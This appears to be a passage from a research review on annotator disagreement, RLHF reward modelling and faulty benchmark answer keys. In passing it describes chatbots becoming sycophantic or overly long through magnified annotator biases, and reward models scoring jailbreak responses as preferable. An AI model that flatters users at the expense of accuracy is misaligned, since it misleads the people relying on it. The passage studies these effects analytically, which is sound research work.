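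The overall winner was a language model that was given examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Those examples produced large gains, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model, which fits the broader finding that group membership predicts an individual's labels only weakly when better evidence is available. All three leading teams predicted individual labels first and then counted them to get the soft label. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether models can predict the labels of people who labeled none of the training data, such as a website's users.

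### Predicting variance and explanations

If the goal is only to identify comments that will divide people, a model could predict the amount of disagreement directly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tested this on three datasets of offensive, hateful or toxic comments, using only the text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance in the grades was about 0.3 to 0.45. Predicting the whole distribution of grades and calculating the variance from it worked about as well as predicting the variance itself.

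Variance does not distinguish opposite camps from a general spread, so Zhang and Çöltekin also defined an opposition index,

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where the three terms are the shares of annotators who chose the low, high and middle grades. It is 1 when half the annotators are at each extreme. If six people gave the joke the top grade and four the bottom one, its index would be 0.8. For comments with an index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4.

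Part of this apparent failure to detect polarisation is what a good model should do. With four or five labels per comment, some of the most extreme splits arise by luck, and new annotators would be less divided. A model that predicts the typical split will therefore predict less division than the most extreme observed splits show. Zhang and Çöltekin also point out that polarised comments were rare in training, and that some of the causes of polarisation come from the annotators rather than the text.

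Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tried to predict the reasons a particular annotator would give, using VariErr and a set of paraphrase judgements, each with four annotators. They first checked whether annotators have recognisable habits. From a single VariErr label and explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. From 50 labels and their explanations, it was right 96.4 percent of the time.

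Next they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate each annotator. It predicted that person's VariErr labels with 54.5 percent accuracy when given a profile and 50 examples, and 63.8 percent after fine-tuning on the person's work. A further stage trained it to prefer that annotator's explanation over another annotator's explanation for the same label. Label accuracy did not improve (62.7 percent), but another language model, asked which of the four annotators each output most resembled, chose correctly 32.8 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent. On the paraphrase data, the figure rose from 51.2 to 56.0 percent. The model had clearly learned habits that show up over many explanations, though a single imitation from the VariErr set was barely recognisable. Each dataset had only four annotators, so it is too early to say whether the method works for larger groups.

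### Calibration when people disagree

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of whether a classifier's confidence is justified, sorts predictions into bins by confidence. It compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that match the recorded label:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total.

If annotators split six to four on every comment in a test set, a perfect model gives the majority label a probability of 0.6 each time. Measured against the majority labels, its accuracy is 100 percent and its confidence is 60 percent, so its calibration error is 0.4. To reduce that error to zero, the model would have to give the majority label a probability of 1, even though four in ten annotators disagree with it.

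*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* demonstrates the problem on real data, using natural language inference items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item. The dataset's creators chose items on which earlier annotators had been divided. An "oracle" that reported the actual split among the 100 labels had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, had an error of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than a perfect prediction of human opinion.

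Rescaling RoBERTa's confidence cut its calibration error to 0.03, but the average distance between its output and the distribution of human labels only fell from 0.26 to 0.22 (measured as half the Manhattan distance). A team that looked only at calibration error would have thought the problem almost solved. Rescaling produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

The standard measure is still useful for estimating how often the model's top answer will match a majority vote, but it does not test whether the model correctly predicts the share of annotators who choose each label. The results of these two tests would differ less on ordinary data than on ChaosNLI, because ordinary data has more clear items.

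### Few labels make an uncertain target

Measuring a model against the split in human opinion requires enough labels per item to estimate that split. If six of ten annotators label a comment toxic, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the wider pool who would do the same runs from about 31 to 83 percent. With 60 out of 100, it runs from 50 to 69 percent. Three labels can't represent a six-to-four split, and if 60 percent of a pool would call a comment toxic, three randomly chosen members will all give the same label 28 percent of the time.

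The best soft-label score on the irony data was a Manhattan distance of 0.422, or an average gap of 21 percentage points between the predicted and observed shares. Always predicting the most common distribution gave a gap of 26 points. Some of this error was unavoidable because irony items had only about five labels on average. If the annotator pool is evenly divided on an item, even a model that predicts an even split will miss the share among five random annotators by an average of 19 points. The unavoidable gap is smaller for less divided items, so the best system may still have had room to improve, but probably by much less than 21 points.

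Aroyo and Welty found that about 15 workers per sentence were enough for the distribution of answers to stop changing. But their published chart adds up the answers for 30 sentences, and a total can settle long before the split on any one sentence does. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* gives a more useful benchmark. It draws 20 of the 100 votes for each item and scores them as if they were a model's prediction. These 20 votes were far closer to the full split than RoBERTa's output was. The comparison slightly favors them, since they are among the 100 they are scored against, but it shows that sampling alone doesn't explain current models' scores.

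Only the test set needs many labels per item, because a model can learn how annotators split from single labels on many similar training comments.

### Objections

One objection to keeping every label is that it also keeps accidental errors. If each annotator misclicks 10 percent of the time, a plainly harmless comment gets a soft label of about 0.1 for "toxic", as if one person in ten sincerely objected. VariErr's annotators rejected 11 percent of their own labels on review, so the worry is realistic. Modelling each annotator separately partly addresses it, because random slips follow no pattern and have little effect on what the model learns about that person. But an annotator who misunderstands the instructions will repeat the same error, and the model will learn it as a point of view. Cabitza and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem.

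A harder objection is that some views are wrong. The 70 percent of annotators who mistake a friendly dialect greeting for an insult have misunderstood it rather than seen it from another perspective. A perspectivist can reply that keeping their labels doesn't require believing them, and that a jury of dialect speakers would label the greeting correctly. This is a good reply, but it depends on knowing that dialect speakers are the right people to ask, which the labels can't establish. Anyone who equates truth with consensus also can't give this reply.

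Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) take the broadest position in *The Consensus Trap*. They reviewed 346 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the idea of a single ground truth rests on the fallacy that disagreement is technical noise. In their view, annotation projects manufacture ground truth through choices about recruitment, instructions, pay and voting.

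The review gives good reason to believe that such choices affect labels, but it can't show that the assumption of a single truth is mistaken in general. Munir and colleagues started with 30,897 papers and selected them partly by keywords such as "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism", which made papers critical of the assumption more likely to be included. Three conferences on human-computer interaction and fairness supplied 74 percent of the final set, while NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, supplied 5 percent. The researchers then looked for recurring themes and did not estimate how many labelling tasks lack a correct answer.

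Some of their evidence assumes that correct answers exist, such as a finding that people with relevant lived experience label certain data more accurately than paid crowd workers. They also take the 14 percent of classifications that changed under Gordon and colleagues' juries as a sign that truth depends on who is included, but a change in the decision does not show a change in the truth. People produce labels, but how they do so does not affect whether a field contains corn. The single-truth assumption is wrong for questions like whether a joke is offensive, where the answer consists of people's reactions, but it is sound for many others.

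Then there is the practical complaint that a website must either remove the joke or leave it up. Predicting a split does not prevent a decision, and it allows a better one. Suppose leaving the joke up does harm c₁ to each reader who finds it toxic, and removing it does harm c₂ to each reader who does not. If q is the share who find it toxic, the website should remove it when

q c₁ > (1 − q) c₂.

With q = 0.6 and equal harms, the joke is removed. If a wrongful removal is twice as bad, the joke is kept, because 0.6 is less than 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A model trained on majority labels would give an output close to 1 and recommend removal in both cases. Someone still has to choose c₁ and c₂, or the members of a jury, and using a majority vote makes that choice implicitly.

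Cost is the hardest objection to answer. At ChaosNLI's rate of 100 labels per item, a test set of 1,500 items would need 150,000 labels, enough to label 50,000 items three times each. Cabitza and colleagues concede that collecting many opinions can be impractical in medicine. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest spending more on comments that a model predicts will be divisive, but the correlations between predicted and actual disagreement are below 0.5, so the model would miss many divisive comments. Projects that already pay for three labels per item can at least keep the individual labels, which were all Davani and colleagues needed.

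Storing individual labels also puts annotators' privacy at risk. If 50 explanations are enough to recognise their author among four people, removing names from a dataset may not keep its annotators anonymous. Chen and colleagues warn that models of individuals could be used to infer private characteristics, and say building such models should require consent.

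## Preference labels and language models

The labels discussed so far place a single item in a category or on a scale. Chatbot developers often ask for a comparison instead. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then chooses the better response. The developers train a reward model on these choices to predict which response annotators would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

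### From comparisons to a chatbot

A reward model gives each response a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and annotators' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time. Training uses cross-entropy loss with "A" and "B" as the categories, so the ideal output again matches the share of recorded labels. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, the fitted gap is

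r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

When 60 percent of annotators prefer A, the gap is 0.41 whether the other 40 percent slightly prefer B or think A is dangerous. It is also 0.41 if every annotator would choose A six times out of ten. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

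Next, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model gives each a score r, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal chatbot's probability for each response is the original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the original chatbot gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained chatbot favours A by 60 to 40, as the annotators did. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 58 times as often as B, so a three-to-two majority among annotators can turn into nearly uniform behaviour.

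Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the same formula without a separate reward model. It uses as the reward the change in a response's log-probability relative to the original chatbot.

### What pooling does

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit to each of the well-off 80 percent by one unit and raises it by 20 units for each of the others. Mentioning them then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units. But four in five comparisons favor leaving the grants out, so the reward for doing so is higher by 1.39. If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the labels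 would be the same, but leaving the grants out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

They also worked out what happens with three or more responses. If annotators' differences are hidden from the reward model, it ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others. The Borda count, an old voting rule, produces the same ranking. To see why, note that the loss is lowest when its slope with respect to every reward is zero, which requires

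Σ_b P(a preferred to b) = Σ_b 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

for each response a. The left side adds up a's actual win rates. The right side rises with r_a, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

A reward model fitted to pooled preference labels can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B loses to A but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70 percent. The fitted reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A, which implies that 58 percent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. Without C in the data, A would have the higher reward. The majority could also make A win by misreporting its ranking. If it claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn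 that annotators who understand the system have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can assign any reward to any response. Real datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so the theorem is only a guide to what pooling tends to do. Pooling can also be harmless when the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response, because the fitted ranking then generally matches the ranking by average benefit.

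Hidden differences can come from the labelling scheme as well as from the annotators. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both gets no information about which criterion the annotator was using. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. The figure was 52.4 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 3.7 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers.

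### How often annotators disagree, and why

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotators' labels for two large preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the scores. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

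The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements. The table shows the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14 | 22 |
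| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20 | 0 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can attribute a disagreement to that difference even when one annotator made a mistake. If four annotators with identical tastes each picked the wrong response 12 percent of the time, they would split on 40 percent of pairs. Mistakes are a harder explanation to defend for the pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions (11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2).

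Asking the same people to repeat their comparisons can help distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot responses to questions from their own past conversations, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of cases. They did so 74 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. A change to "about the same" counted as a different choice, so outright reversals were probably rarer than these figures suggest. Still, at least some of the disagreement between annotators must come from individual annotators being inconsistent.

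Agreement can be higher when annotators answer a precise question. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of doctoral students judged each pair by a written criterion, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70. They dropped the 15 percent of samples on which they could not reach a consensus. The written criteria may have raised agreement, but so may the annotators' similarity.

Some datasets include only aggregated labels, which hide disagreement among annotators. HelpSteer2 at first contained only average scores. Its developers later released the individual scores, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges other projects to do the same. The paper also argues that asking annotators to choose between two responses loses information that separate ratings would preserve. An annotator who likes both responses must still pick one or declare a tie.

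In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three responses to a prompt separately. In one of their examples, some people date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. For 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the prompt's three annotators. Chua and colleagues take this to suggest that picking a single winner discards valid answers. But the annotators accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have passed the same test. The annotators' written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded answers made sense from a local point of view.

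### From annotators' habits to a chatbot's behaviour

Annotators may also share a preference that has little to do with quality. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that annotators as a whole often favour longer responses, though individuals differ in how much detail they want.

Training can magnify a small bias of this kind. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 55 percent of the time. The reward gap is only 0.20, but with β = 0.1 the trained chatbot gives the longer response about seven times as often as the shorter one. If the reward model has learned that length itself is good, the chatbot can also get a higher reward by writing responses longer than any the annotators saw. The same arithmetic would apply if annotators slightly favoured a confident tone or agreement with the user. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy when it makes responses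 less accurate. The size of the effect depends on the data and the penalty.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the most direct experiment on how annotators and label handling affect the trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They turned the ratings into preferences and used DPO to train seven language models on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses. The table shows the average change in toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no DPO training.

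| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One annotator's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues stress that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and they infer that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging, which also discards the disagreement, worked almost as well. Majority voting may be a poor way to combine five-point ratings from about three people, who can easily choose three different grades. The researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why the majority labels did little better than labels from one random annotator. Only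 about 15 percent of the responses had unanimous labels, so the models trained on them had far less data.

The scale results also need care because annotators used only a five-point scale. The researchers later converted these ratings to three-point and two-point scales, dropping the neutral ones for the two-point version. The experiment therefore measures the harm from discarding detail, not how people would answer a yes-or-no question.

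The demographic effects were smaller. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The paper also reports that men found the responses "18% less toxic", but it was their odds of giving a higher toxicity rating that were 18 percent lower.

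The emotional awareness results are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini scored the models. Black and conservative participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants had, so the groups apparently applied different standards. GPT-4o-mini may share the standards of the White and liberal participants. Two experts agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time on 50 responses, but a fairer test would have asked each group to rate the models trained on its own feedback. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators changes a model, but it does not show which group's ratings produce a better one.

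### Preferences formed on the spot

Training language models on preference labels assumes that annotators have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Some respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Later experiments found that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, so wording and order can change the answer.

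Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 20 percent of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Among pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

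They then sorted 44 inconsistent PRISM cases by cause and attributed 57 percent to a lack of any real preference and 32 percent to preferences constructed on the spot. These shares don't show how common such responses are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The sorting is also partly circular, because a case counted as a missing preference if its content, such as a greeting, gave no basis for one. Every inconsistency about generic content therefore landed in that category.

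Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. However, someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict annotators instead of careful ones. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

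If a person's preference is unstable and they would choose A on 75 percent of occasions, the Bradley-Terry formula can treat this as a modest gap in A's favour. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that vary with sensible considerations, but not for choices that depend on wording or order, because a chatbot should not learn that dependence. They also point out that consistent annotators may not share the same meaning. One may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. They advise repeating some items and varying their wording before deciding how to combine the answers. Even a small repeated sample would show whether a dataset contains unstable preferences.

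### Rewards with a spread

One remedy for pooling is a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response instead of a single number. If the rewards follow independent bell curves,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s should mark a response that divides people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell divided pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even when they had trained on every annotator's label. The researchers' own mean-and-spread model reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices about as well as the ordinary models did. That is an improvement, but a weak detector.

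Fang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the size of the spread. They add labels that say whether a response is above each of two quality thresholds, one low and one high. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 percent of people place a response above the first and 50 percent above the second, the response's mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In their experiments, though, the threshold labels came from another reward model or a language model, and a single automatic score per response may not reflect how much people differ.

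Developers must also decide what to do with the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. This cut the share of harmful responses preferred on the jailbreak prompts to 13.4 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for the ordinary combined model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. But the rule gives even a small group of objectors something close to a veto, which may be appropriate for dangerous instructions but not for jokes.

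### Rewards for groups and individuals

Group-aware methods learn a separate reward function for each group and combine them by an explicit rule. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, trains the chatbot to maximise the average reward of the worst-served group. This protects a minority that pooling would outvote, but it requires comparing rewards between groups, and the preference labels don't determine how their reward scales compare. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices. The zero point developers choose for each group's rewards can therefore affect which group counts as worst served.

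The groups are also far from uniform. In Ali and colleagues' data, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity. Chua and colleagues add that a method designed for diversity may still select one response for everybody. If some people want two sentences and others want two pages, for example, a compromise may suit neither group.

Personalisation avoids the compromise of a pooled reward by learning what each user wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of people want direct answers and 40 percent want careful caveats, a single chatbot will disappoint one group, but a personalised one could satisfy both. It could learn a list of numbers to represent each user, as jury learning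 does for annotators, or read notes about the user before answering. The paper cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on a benchmark of personalised tasks.

Users do not always prefer personalised responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared responses written with and without access to notes about them. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised response 38.7 percent of the time and the other one 41.9 percent of the time. When the chatbot was told to use the notes wherever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. The researchers had picked pairs in which the notes made a large difference, so the results may not apply to everyday use. Automatic judges chose the personalised responses much more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on these judges would probably personalise too much.

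The more serious objection is that personalisation can reinforce a user's errors. Suppose 5 percent of users believe that antibiotics cure colds and prefer responses that agree with them. In pooled data, the other 95 percent outvote them, and the reward for agreeing is 2.94 lower than the reward for disagreeing. A reward model fitted to a single user who holds the belief would favour agreement, and the chatbot would confirm the belief each time it came up. Gârbacea concedes that personalisation can create filter bubbles, lock in people's values and make manipulation easier, and proposes to allow it only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Such limits could rule out dangerous advice, but somebody would have to decide which beliefs are errors and which are matters of taste.

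### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a chatbot should behave. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model acts as the annotator and compares responses against a list of principles. The list makes the developers' choices visible and can settle cases that annotators would otherwise decide by habit, such as whether to answer an ambiguous question or ask for clarification.

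Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may impose the values of the few people who wrote them. Principles also need interpretation, since annotators disagree about what "helpful" means and instructing a language model to be helpful doesn't resolve that disagreement. A more detailed rule requires the people writing it to choose one interpretation over another.

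Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores chatbots' answers. For 21 of the prompts, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the scoring model gave compliance the higher score every time. A chatbot that refused such prompts because its developer had a clear rule requiring it would have scored lower for following that rule.

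## Errors in the labels used for testing

WildBench gave lower scores to chatbots that followed a rule its scoring model did not apply. An ordinary test set can also mark a correct answer as wrong, because the people who wrote its answer key made mistakes. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller audited ten test sets. Guo (2026) notes in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that their work showed such mistakes can change how models rank. Tests have since become harder to write and to check, and several audits from 2026 report that between a quarter and two thirds of the questions they examined had faults.

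### The ceiling on a perfect score

Suppose a fraction e of the answers in a key are wrong, and each question has one accepted answer. A perfect model loses every question with a wrong key, so it scores 1 − e. For any other model, let a be its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions and m the share of the key's mistakes that it repeats. Its score is

S = (1 − e)a + em.

If 10 percent of the answers in a test's key are wrong (e = 0.1), a perfect model scores 90 percent. A model that is right on 95 percent of the questions with a correct key and repeats 80 percent of the wrong answers in the key scores 93.5 percent.

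*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5 percent of the labels are wrong in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned litigation documents that models sort into categories. A model that classified every page correctly would therefore score about 89.5 percent, yet the audit discusses a result of 98.8 percent. A model with that score differs from the recorded labels on only 1.2 percent of pages, so it must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. Some of these matches may come from memorization, because about 35 percent of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

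Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models the most. If a share e of the questions have wrong keys, and a model answers a share r of those correctly and matches the wrong key on a share m, the errors lower its measured score by e(r − m). A model that guesses among four options loses nothing, because it matches the right answer and the wrong key equally often. When e is 0.1, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options loses 4.7 points, and a perfect model loses 10.

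If every model's mistakes were spread evenly like this, wrong keys would shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. The order changes when a weaker model repeats more of the key's mistakes than a stronger one. Model 1 falls behind the less accurate model 2 if

a₁ − a₂ < [e / (1 − e)] (m₂ − m₁).

If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong (e = 0.1), a model that repeats half of those mistakes can score higher than a model that repeats none, even when the second model is up to 5.6 percentage points more accurate on the correctly keyed questions.

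As models improve, wrong keys also cause a larger share of their apparent errors. If 5 percent of keys are wrong and a model never gives the same wrong answers, those keys cause 21 percent of its apparent errors when it answers 80 percent of the other questions correctly, and 84 percent when it answers 99 percent correctly. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 older tests and found that the share of models' apparent errors caused by faulty questions or keys varied widely. It was 77 percent on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, but only 5 percent on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. It is therefore risky to assume that the last few percent of errors on an old test all come from faulty questions or keys.

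### Recent audits

The table shows what five audits found. They define a fault differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Items examined | Judged faulty | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% | Human reviewers, after an AI-assisted review |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 27.4% or 34.1% | A researcher using agents, or engineers |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% | Researchers, after an agent's review |
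| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 62.8% | Researchers, after an agent's review |
| 168 benchmarks | 34,285 | 25.7% | A language model |

FrontierMath consists mostly of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a researcher days. Experts who reviewed a random sample a second time for Epoch AI, which maintains the test, found errors in about one in 20 problems. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The June 12 changelog entry in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, so the expert reviewers had evidently missed most of the errors.

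If each of these errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58 percent on the original version. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the easier tiers and 88 percent on the hardest. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. The formula predicts this if no model had learned many of the errors in the answer key, which are harder to learn when the problems are private.

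SWE-Bench Pro is a programming benchmark that uses hidden tests instead of a written answer key. A model edits a program and the hidden tests determine whether the edit works, so a faulty test acts like a wrong label. In one task, the instructions showed one space before a table entry but the hidden tests required two. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two separate reviews followed. In the first, agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times before a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken.

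The fault categories in the two reviews overlapped in 74 percent of cases. The reviews differed most over tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. The reviews were not fully independent, since the engineers could read the filter's analysis after forming their own view. Neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed faults there. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

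The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Not counting tasks with lax tests, the engineers judged about 25 percent of tasks to be broken in ways that should make correct solutions fail. Models must have passed some of these tasks anyway. They may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the original code in training, or the engineers may have been too quick to call a task broken.

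### Text-to-SQL rankings

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an agent check the recorded queries in two tests by running further queries on the databases. Two researchers then checked every example the agent flagged, and a group of four settled their disagreements. The team also searched for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases. The most common cause was that annotators misunderstood the data. In other cases they swapped latitude and longitude, or treated "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12. In BIRD, one of the two tests, about 30 percent of the faulty examples had an ambiguous question.

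Jin and colleagues then took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it and reran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. SFT CodeS-15B dropped from 56 to 52 percent, partly because, like the annotators, it had failed to exclude duplicates when counting.

Before the corrections, the systems' ranking on the 100 questions closely matched their ranking on the full set of 1,534, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation between their rankings on the original and corrected 100 questions was only 0.32, but with 16 systems, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. CHESS went from wrong to right on 26 questions. For 14 of these, the researchers had rewritten the question or its background information as well as the query recorded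 as the correct answer, so some of the gain may come from clearer questions.

BIRD also has a hidden test set, but it may not be a safer basis for ranking systems. *SALUS* (2026) reports that when two systems' scores on the public set were too close to separate statistically, the systems still ranked in the same order on the hidden set far more often than chance would predict. It suggests that both sets contain similar annotation errors, which reward the same systems. That is possible, but the matching order could also reflect real differences between systems, which can exist without being statistically significant and would carry over to a clean test set too.

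### The audit of 168 benchmarks

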